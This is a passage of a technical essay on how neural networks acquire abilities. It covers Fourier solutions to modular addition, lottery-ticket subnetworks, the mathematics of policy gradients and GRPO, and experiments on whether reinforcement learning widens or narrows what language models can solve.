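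He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden units on all 529 pairs of numbers below 23. Every hidden unit has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers. These weights are random before training, but afterwards they trace an almost perfect cosine wave when plotted in order from 0 to 22. The experimenters used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different frequencies, and found that each unit's weights had converged to a single frequency. All 11 possible frequencies appeared somewhere in the network.

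Waves are useful here because they turn numbers into angles. If the numbers 0 to 22 are spaced evenly around a circle, 17 is 17/23 of a turn and 9 is 9/23 of a turn. Adding them gives 26/23 of a turn. A full turn returns to the starting point, so this ends at 3/23 of a turn, and 3 is the remainder when 26 is divided by 23.

The learned weights carry this out as follows. For a unit with frequency k, write ω = 2πk/p, and let φ be the starting point, or phase, of its wave. The unit receives

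cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) × cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

The unit then applies a non-linear function. He and colleagues used a square for the theory and max(0, ·) in the experiments. Squaring the last factor gives ½ + ½cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ), which now contains the sum x + y. The unit's output weight for each candidate answer z follows cos(ωz + 2φ), which has the same doubled phase. The phases within each frequency are spread evenly, so most of the terms cancel when the network adds up the units, leaving a result proportional to cos(ω(x + y − z)). This is largest when z is the correct answer. At a low frequency, neighbouring answers score nearly as high, but combining several frequencies separates them from the correct one.

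In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found a circular representation of this kind in a small transformer. Zhong and colleagues then found others the same year and distinguished two methods that networks use, which they called the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of two points on the circle to add their angles. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and computes the sum from the midpoint's direction. The calculation above is closer to the Pizza, because the factor cos(ω(x − y)/2) weakens the signal when the two points are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is therefore close to the centre.

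The designers supplied the table of answers and a network that could represent this solution, but no angles, waves or rule for combining them. Mathematicians have long known the trigonometry behind the method, but the network started without it or, in the terms of the digit puzzle, without F or G. Training included every pair, so the network could have stored the table instead of developing a method.

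When researchers withhold some of the pairs, the network often memorises the rest first and starts answering the withheld ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that the method can be present well before then, so a researcher who tested only the answers would date its arrival far too late. The experimenters read the phases from trained networks and used them to build cleaned-up versions. Where the original networks scored only 0.40%, partly because many of their training labels were wrong, the cleaned-up versions scored 95.8%. The experimenters conclude that grokking "sharpens" an algorithm "that was already there". Earlier training had built that algorithm, so the finding does not imply that training only amplifies existing structure.

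### Lottery tickets and untrained subnetworks

Training can also be read as selecting from what the random initial weights already contain. He et al. found something similar in modular addition. Each unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequency that begins strongest and best aligned with the output weights grows fastest until it dominates. They proved this for a simplified version of the network and called it a lottery ticket mechanism. But any list of 23 numbers can be written as a mixture of waves, so the random weights contained those frequencies only in the sense that every list does. Training still had to remove the other frequencies, double the phases and balance the units against each other.

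The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by Frankle and Carbin in 2018. It holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could match the whole network's performance if trained alone from its original weights. Because the ticket still needs training, the hypothesis implies that some starting points are better than others, not that the network contains the solution before training. Even this claim has less support in language models. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) notes that earlier researchers had found such subnetworks early in training but not at initialisation.

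Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, made a stronger claim, that some subnetworks perform well with no training of their weights at all. They left every weight at its random value and gave it a score. The network used only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and gradient descent adjusted the scores. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

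| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, untrained subnetwork | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50, untrained subnetwork | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

A network with 69 million random weights therefore contained a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with 21.8 million. Training the large network's weights gave 78.1% accuracy, almost five points more than the subnetwork. The subnetwork in the table came from a network whose weights had equal size and random sign within each layer. When the weights were drawn from a bell curve instead, accuracy was only 67.95%.

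*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that this holds in general. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. If random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has about a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of a given target weight, so the random network would need about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of matching that weight. Far fewer are enough if the network can add several together, because 20 random numbers can be combined into about a million different sums. Networks of a practical size can therefore contain good approximations to many useful networks.

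Whether this counts as supplied variation depends on what "supplied" is meant to explain. The proof covers every target network of the right size, including one that labels every cat a dog, so a large random network contains both right and wrong answers. With all its weights in use, it gives random outputs. Everything that distinguishes the good subnetwork comes from the choice of weights, and in the Wide ResNet-50 there are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30% of them. Gradient descent made that choice using the labelled photographs. The good subnetwork exists in the random network in the sense that a proof exists among all possible strings of text. Its existence would not help a developer who examined the random network predict what training will bring out.

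Small networks also count against the idea that training only uncovers what is already there. Barak and colleagues trained single units that apply a sine wave to a weighted sum of the inputs. To compute a parity of three inputs by deletion alone, such a unit would have to keep exactly the three relevant weights, and these would already need suitable sizes, which random weights seldom have. Training found parities with these units anyway, by changing the weights.

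The initial weights still influence the result. They largely determined how long the parity networks took to learn, and in modular addition they determined which frequency each unit learned. But in both cases, networks with different random initial weights arrived at the same kind of solution.

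## Why reinforcement learning depends on what a model already tries

The networks in the parity and addition experiments received the right answer with every example. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a good answer before training can make that answer more likely.

### The gradient for three answers

Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem, and only the third is correct. It calculates a raw score θ for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

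π(a) = exp(θₐ) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃)).

Researchers call these probabilities the model's policy. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, the average reward V is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over the three answers. Raising θₐ slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on V gives the policy gradient:

∂V/∂θₐ = π(a) × (r(a) − V).

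The term r(a) − V is the answer's advantage, A(a), which is its reward minus the model's average reward. If the three answers have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the third is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, then V is 0.01. The push on the correct answer's score is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the pushes on the other two are −0.007 and −0.0029.

If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, the supervised gradient on that answer's score is 0.99. The policy gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by the probability that the model already gives the answer. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the policy gradient is therefore a million times weaker than the supervised gradient.

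A language model has far too many possible outputs to sum over, so training estimates the gradient from sampled attempts. Training strongly reinforces the correct answer whenever the model samples it, but in this example that happens in only one attempt in 100.

### When every attempt fails

A popular method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with each other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give its formula for the advantage of attempt i:

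Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but implementations add a small constant to it, so each advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then contributes nothing to the update for that problem. The failures don't make the wrong answers less likely. The reward also contributes nothing when all eight attempts succeed.

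With a success rate of p per attempt, a group of eight contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸. This gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a success | Groups needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

If training returns to each problem 20 times and makes eight attempts each time, it makes 160 attempts per problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 15%. Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include a success, but they use proportionally more compute. At a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, regardless of group size.

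### Two ways to use an advantage

Training can also change the probabilities by exponential reweighting:

new π(a) = old π(a) × exp(ηA(a)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Here η is the step size. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that a method called natural policy gradient produces exactly this update when every action has its own score. When η is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA, so each probability changes by about

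η × π(a) × (r(a) − V).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, with reward in place of fitness. In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. The equation describes reproduction without mutation, so a type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

A rare answer can still spread quickly. If the correct answer earns 1 and all others earn 0, each update multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(η). With η at 1, an answer that starts at one in a million passes 50% after 14 updates. The plain softmax gradient also multiplies the change to each answer's score by π(a), the answer's current probability, so with two possible answers and the same η, it takes about 500,000 updates to pass 50%.

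However, the figure of 14 depends on knowing the advantage of an answer the model has hardly ever given. When Chen and colleagues apply the exponential update to a language model's tokens, they estimate the advantages from samples, and the estimate is zero for any token that didn't appear. When a rare token does appear, the formula divides by its probability and may give a very large estimate, so their analysis assumes that no token's probability falls below some minimum.

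In practice, training also uses clipping, which stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% in one update, but a token at one in a million can rise only to 1.2 in a million. Raising the rarer token to 50% would take 72 such updates, even if every one included a success.

### Rewards at the end of a chain

Most solutions take several steps, so the chance of finding one is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a task has ten steps with four options each, only one option is right at each step, and the model picks at random. It succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576). The gradient on the score of the right option at any step is three quarters of that success probability, so each extra step divides the gradient by four.

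Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. If the model chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient for a long chain with H intermediate states is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With 600 intermediate states, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹. This is the exact gradient, so more samples would not make it larger. A tiny gradient may therefore mean that a policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely reaches the reward. Other methods solve the chain efficiently by tracking which states they have visited and favouring new ones.

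The gradient can also point away from the best policy. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two positions, left and right. The penalty is 1 per step for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for switching. The agent cannot take its position into account, so it chooses "right" with the same probability in both. If it nearly always chooses "left", a single "right" adds a penalty of 2 for crossing and 2 for coming back. Crossing lowers the total penalty only if the agent then chooses "right" several more times.

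DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, explain why the gradient misses the benefit of choosing "right" twice. If the agent chooses "right" with a small probability ε, it does so twice with a probability of about ε². The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and at that scale ε² is negligible beside ε. In their version of the example, an agent that starts by choosing "right" less than about 32% of the time learns never to choose it, although always choosing it would be best. They propose making the agent keep to a sampled choice for k steps, so that training accounts for the combined effect of several departures.

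### Never exactly zero

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite score is positive, so the rule that zero stays zero never strictly applies to it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a softmax policy eventually reaches the best possible performance. Their proof requires exact gradients, a separate score for every action in every state, and a nonzero chance of starting in each state during training. They conjecture that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

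This is little help in practice. If a solution depends on ten tokens that each have a probability of 1%, the model will produce it on average at most once in 10²⁰ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, the expected wait for the first success would be about 3,000 years. Bhandari and Russo also note that when a softmax policy is nearly certain, changing its scores barely changes its probabilities, so a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer is hard to correct.

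### What shared weights add

In the examples so far, each answer or action has had its own score. A language model calculates all its scores from the same weights, so rewarding one output also changes the probabilities of others.

Suppose that each output's score is a weighted sum of features, and measure those features relative to the model's average output. Rewarding an output y changes the score of another output y′ by

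η × A(y) × (φ₁(y)φ₁(y′) + … + φₘ(y)φₘ(y′)).

If the two outputs have similar features, y′ becomes more likely even though the model has never sampled it. Breeders see the same effect when they select for one trait and a genetically correlated trait changes with it.

In the digit puzzle, F rotates a string and G adds three to its first digit. To solve "F, then G", the model needs two habits. It must write down the result of F, and it must apply G to that result rather than to the original string. Suppose the model solves a hard version of the puzzle once in a million attempts, while some easier problems reward the first habit and others reward the second. If training on the easier problems adds 3 to the score for each habit, the odds of an output with both rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The model then solves the hard version about once in 2,500 attempts, although it was never rewarded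 for solving it. About one in 310 groups of eight attempts will now contain a success, so training directly on the hard version can begin to work.

Shared weights can therefore supply some of the variation that mutation and recombination supply in evolution. This works here because the easy and hard problems share features, much as the simpler terms of a staircase function help a network find the harder ones. If the model represented "write down the result of F" differently in every problem, success on one would not help with another. Training can also change the features, but its information still comes only from outputs the model has sampled.

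### How shared weights can lose solutions

Shared weights can also make a correct solution less likely. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a language model as a mixture of fixed strategies that it uses on every problem. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(τf) and then rescales the probabilities, where f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ is the amount of training.

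Take an invented benchmark where only algebra solves 80% of the problems and only a diagram solves the other 20%. Each method always works on its own problems. If training raises the share of attempts that use algebra from 60% to 90%, the scores change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 56% | 74% |
| pass@3 | 91% | 85% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 91% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, any change to the mixture that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. This may not hold if each strategy is merely the best at some problems. If a third strategy nearly matches two specialists on their own problems and does much better elsewhere, the model can shift from both specialists to that strategy without lowering its success rate on any problem.

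Liu proves that the pass@k curves must cross, with the trained model ahead at small k and behind at large k, if training lowers the success rate on one problem and only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems. If a better strategy also solves the hardest problems, the losses may fall on easier ones and the curves need not cross. Liu also proves that no problem's success rate would fall if each problem had its own policy and training used exact gradients.

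Liu concludes from these results that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the strategies and their success rates never change. The mechanism Wang and colleagues propose, in which training makes single steps more reliable, would violate that assumption.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to limited sampling instead. If training could calculate the exact average reward for each problem separately, it would make any solution with a nonzero probability more likely. In practice, most groups of sampled answers don't include a rare solution, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights. The solution may become too rare to find before training has rewarded it often enough. Zhou's formal result assumes, rather than derives, that training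 makes a model certain of a correct approach if its starting success rate is above some threshold, and certain of a wrong one otherwise.

Larger groups should reduce the losses that Zhou describes, but the losses in Liu's model would remain even with perfect gradients.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, derives a limit on how many times the pass@k curves from before and after training can cross, whatever the training method. The limit depends on the difference between the share of problems with a success rate below u before training and the share after. The curves can cross at most as many times as this difference changes sign as u increases from 0 to 1. Liu proves the same bound.

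Yang's data also contradict the common assumption that a problem's success rate after training depends only on its rate before. One starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Under one version of the assumption, training raises the success rate of every problem that starts above some rate and lowers that of every problem that starts below it. The curves could then cross at most once.

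This kind of divergence lowers pass@k even when the average success rate stays the same. If a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, its average pass@256 is 92%. If training raises one rate to 2% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yang suggests that the outcome depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training sharpens the starting model's preferences, for instance by squaring every probability and rescaling, and the correct answer starts at 10% on two problems. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, and squaring reduces the correct answer's probability to 1.2%. On the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each, and squaring raises it to 53%. Rewards for correct answers would then raise both probabilities, but from very different starting points.

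### How well the starting model must cover good answers

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a coverage coefficient to measure how well the starting model covers the target policy's responses. The coefficient is the largest factor by which any response is more probable under the target policy than under the starting model. The target policy is the one that scores best after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the target policy gives a proof half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

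They separately count the rewards an algorithm has to collect and the samples it has to draw. A standard method that explores only by sampling from its current policy may need a number of rewards roughly equal to the coverage coefficient. With deliberate exploration, the number of rewards can depend on the number of features and the accuracy required, regardless of coverage. A reward for one response also gives information about others with related features.

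The number of samples is harder to reduce. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that uses the model only by sampling from it needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to a cap set by the penalty. It can avoid this only by checking the rewards of a substantial fraction of all possible responses. In the example behind the proof, one hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can sample from the starting model until that response appears, or try different weights until some make the response likely. The number of weights it must try grows exponentially with the number of features. The digit puzzle with two habits is easier because rewards on other problems help the algorithm find the right weights.

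The theorem assumes that the features are fixed, as in a network where training changes only the last layer, and that some setting of the weights produces the target policy. It therefore leaves open whether a network that can build new features needs less coverage.

Foster and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and roughly as little sampling as the theorem allows. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model but obtains their rewards only when a pair differs in a way that the earlier data don't cover. This would be useful where sampling is fast and checking is slow, such as when people have to read each proof.

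### Bonuses and restarts

An exploration bonus favours responses whose value is still uncertain, much as novelty search favours robots that stop in unfamiliar places. XPO, a method Foster and colleagues discuss, adds such a bonus to the training objective and needs few rewards, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can always optimise the bonus in a reasonable time. The model also can't learn from an unusual response until it has produced one.

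Agarwal and colleagues analyse a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. For a choice among n actions, it adds a push to each score proportional to

1/n − π(a).

Unlike the policy gradient, this push does not vanish when π(a) is tiny, so it works rather like a constant supply of mutations. It pulls every action towards the same probability. That may be sensible with four actions, but not with every possible sequence of tokens, since nearly all of those are gibberish.

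Developers can also change where attempts begin. Bhandari and Russo's guarantees require that training sometimes start in every part of the environment the best policy would visit. In the ten-step task, a model that starts just before the last step succeeds a quarter of the time. Once it has learned that step, it can start one step earlier and again succeed about a quarter of the time, so it never has to find a one-in-a-million sequence by chance.

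Language models are easy to restart because a partial output is only text, which the model can continue as often as the developer wants. Foster and colleagues show that exploring this way can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of single tokens, if a policy of the same simple form can generate the target responses token by token. In the ten-step task, if each step is one token, the coefficient would fall from about a million to four.

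The developer still needs suitable starting points. In a simulator, the developer may be able to place the agent next to its goal. An attempt at a mathematical proof can start near the end only if most of the proof is supplied, and for a problem that the model never solves, that part usually has to come from a person or a stronger model. The model's own partial outputs require no outside source, but they only include positions that it can already reach.

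## Experiments in which reinforcement learning reweights existing solutions

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more probable, the starting model should solve as many problems as the trained one when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this prediction on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With enough attempts, the starting models usually solved at least as many problems as the trained ones, and often more.

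### More attempts for the starting model

For mathematics, the starting models were base models straight from pretraining. Most were versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Reinforcement learning then trained them on school and competition problems, mostly with a reward only for correct final answers. Each model typically made 128 attempts per problem, or 1,024 on two small sets of competition problems. For programming and images, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, because reinforcement learning on a base model tends to be unstable in those areas.

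The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level questions in mathematics and science, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, some trained models began nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind. Programming and image questions showed the same pattern.

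Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves, on 2,000 competition-level problems, and tested it along the way on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised: pass@1 | Practised: pass@256 | New: pass@1 | New: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
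| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 steps raised one-attempt success by 16 points on the training problems but by only three points on new ones. Over the same steps, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell on both sets. So even among the training problems, there were some the model could no longer solve in 256 attempts.

However, models trained with three of the six algorithms tested finished slightly above the starting model on the new problems at 256 attempts. The largest lead was 0.6 points, or about five problems. On MATH-500, an easier set, all six trained models finished above it, by at most 1.2 points. These small gains do not suggest much new ability, but they contradict the stronger claim that starting models always win when both get enough attempts.

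Comparing individual problems gives a similar result. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a run of 51 programming problems, the trained version failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

Less varied output explains part of the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as uncertain as the starting model's, it solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the starting model. Making 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight also helped slightly.

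### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a starting model making hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, and they argued for checking the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 1% of attempts, but only a tenth of those correct answers come with valid reasoning. Its pass@256 is 92% if only the answers count and 23% if the reasoning has to be valid too. The stricter check would hardly change the pass@256 of a trained model that solves the problem half the time.

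Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions to check for this. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one correct answer with valid reasoning:

| Problems | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They left out one more AIME problem because the starting model's solution skipped steps. Lucky guesses were therefore about as rare for the starting model as for the trained one, and do not seem to explain why the curves crossed. But the samples are small, especially for the competition problems, where guessing matters most. The programming results are better evidence because guesses hardly ever succeed there.

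Perplexity measurements also give some support to reweighting. On the two problems that Yue and colleagues checked, the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model was in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own solutions. On average, then, the trained model's solutions were at least as predictable to the starting model as its own.

### The same network with a teacher

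A network that learns from a stronger model's solutions can do more than reweight the solutions it already has. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its reasoning model R1, a process called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model stayed well ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts. Both models have the same size and design, so the starting network could already represent the extra solutions, but it had to be trained on R1's solutions to produce them.

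Wu and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, training two copies of one starting model on the same problems. One copy learned from supplied solutions, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO copy solved 40.8% and the supervised copy 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO copy solved 55.1%, the supervised copy 66.9% and the starting model 63.2%. At 256 attempts, the supervised copy solved 28 problems that the starting model had not and failed 18 that it had solved, while the DAPO copy gained 12 and lost 34.

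### Longer training

Reinforcement learning may be able to add solutions if it runs longer than it does in most experiments. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues claimed that prolonged training, which they called ProRL, expands what a model can solve, especially outside the subjects its pretraining covered well. They started from a model with 1.5 billion weights distilled from R1. To keep it exploring, they limited how far it could drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

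Wu and colleagues retested the ProRL models with many more attempts per problem. Each model made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most mathematics problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 at the other problems, which included logic puzzles, programming and factual questions. Wu and colleagues deliberately included tasks on which ProRL's developers had reported that the starting model struggled.

The second version of the model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 problems that the base model did not, and failed to solve 175 that the base model did. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved the remaining 793. Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the claim that training adds more where pretraining covered less. But even outside mathematics, newly solved problems made up only 3.6% of the trained model's successes.

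If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven for chance to explain, so the net loss is real, though some of the 48 gains may be luck. The imbalance was smaller in larger models. One with 14 billion weights gained 16 problems and lost 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

On some logic puzzles, the ProRL model's lead over its starting model disappeared when both were allowed more attempts. Graph colouring requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. On a hard version of this task, the ProRL model solved 96% of puzzles in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting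 model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, compared with 40%. On three other tasks, including another kind of graph colouring, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

Those three tasks are the best evidence for expansion in this recheck, though the starting model might have caught up if given even more attempts. That may not matter to someone using the model, since a solution that takes tens of thousands of attempts to find is rarely worth having.

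The models in these comparisons were also small, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and most of the problems were mathematical. Developers rarely release the base models behind their leading systems, so outsiders cannot run the same comparisons on them. A larger base model may contain more solutions for reinforcement learning to amplify, and longer training on more varied tasks may produce more new ones. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

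### Sharpening the starting model without training

The crossing curves do not show how training changes a model's solutions. One possibility is that training only makes the model's likely responses more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by raising each complete response's probability to a fixed power, such as the fourth, and rescaling.

Raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose 60% of responses begin with the word A and come in six equally likely versions, while the other 40% are a single response beginning with B. Raising the first-word probabilities to the fourth power, as a temperature of 0.25 would, gives A about 84%. Raising the whole-response probabilities to the fourth power gives the B response about 98%, because each A response started at 10%.

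In 2025, Karan and Du reported that power sampling brought base models close to GRPO-trained ones on MATH-500. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it recovered only 18% to 27% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on the same benchmark, across three pairs of base and trained models. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. For a base model with 4 billion weights, it scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On AIME 2025, it beat ordinary sampling but roughly tied with always taking the most likely token.

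The sampler may be partly responsible for the failure on AIME. Exact power sampling requires comparing all possible responses, so in practice an algorithm repeatedly rewrites parts of one response and keeps either the old or the new version. On these long problems, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck repeating themselves. But sharpening uses no information about which answers are correct, so reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen while still reweighting solutions the model already had.

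### Borrowing a few words

To find where the trained model's choices mattered, Zhang and colleagues then ran it alongside its starting model on 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. The starting model sampled the next token as usual unless these differed, in which case the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions.

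| Method | Solved in one attempt | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | – |
| Forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own top token wherever the models differed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token wherever they differed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The opening word mattered because the trained model usually began "Alright, I have this problem", whereas the starting model often went straight into calculation. That word alone accounted for 3.2 points, but repeated runs of the unaltered starting model varied by about two points, so its exact share of the improvement is uncertain.

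Inserting the trained model's other frequent words by rule did not help the starting model. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, often before checking its work. Forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at points that seemed suitable cut its success rate to 4.5%. The trained model evidently placed the word better.

Changing 4% of positions still alters a long response many times. In a group of successful responses to problems that the starting model had failed 16 times, the borrowed tokens altered the text about 240 times per response. Three quarters of these alterations were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has shown which of them mattered. Each one also affected everything the starting model wrote next. Its responses were nearly twice as long as usual with borrowed tokens.

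The starting model still wrote about 96% of each successful solution, so it could evidently carry out most of the steps once steered onto a suitable path. Zhang and colleagues note that this result does not show whether the trained model had found paths that were unavailable before training.

With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination with borrowed choices 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the starting model. At least some of the useful changes from training can therefore be separated from the loss of variety, although the combination requires running both models for every token.

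### Improvement without informative rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can raise scores even with spurious rewards, which do not reliably track correctness. A model cannot learn from such rewards which solutions are right, so the improvement must come mainly from existing behaviour that happened to become more common.

Part of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. The usual checker looks for a final answer inside a box, so it can miss a correct answer that a base model puts elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the starting model's score improved on all four benchmarks. They attribute some of the improvement from short training to clearer answers and better instruction-following. The finding that a one-word opening recovers a third of the gain fits this explanation, since the word supplies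 no mathematics.

### Losing solutions at the first step

A model may stop producing a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these explanations using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and another is 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so the experimenters knew which ones the model was missing.

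In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights with reinforcement learning and gave it 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles. Between training steps 50 and 275, its one-attempt success rate rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Step 50 is the baseline because the untrained model followed the required format less than 3% of the time. The final model still solved more puzzles within 256 attempts than the untrained one (38.5% against 22.8%), although learning the format probably accounts for much of the difference.

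The experimenters then supplied the start of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had the model finish it. At step 275, the model completed a solution with the chosen opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. Twenty-eight openings had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these, the final model reached a solution of that kind 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier model had, so training had made the openings rare without removing the ability to finish from them.

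Some of the 175 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost may therefore still be within its abilities if someone supplies the right first line. But the effect is clearest in Countdown because little work remains after the first operation. Zhou and Li found that in longer mathematics problems, models also had more trouble later in the solution.

The same narrowing appeared in a school problem about cookies. The starting model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts, while the trained version never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up an equation instead. Both could solve the problem, so pass@64 did not change. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculations, a measure of their variety, fell by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 41% in a 14-billion-parameter model.

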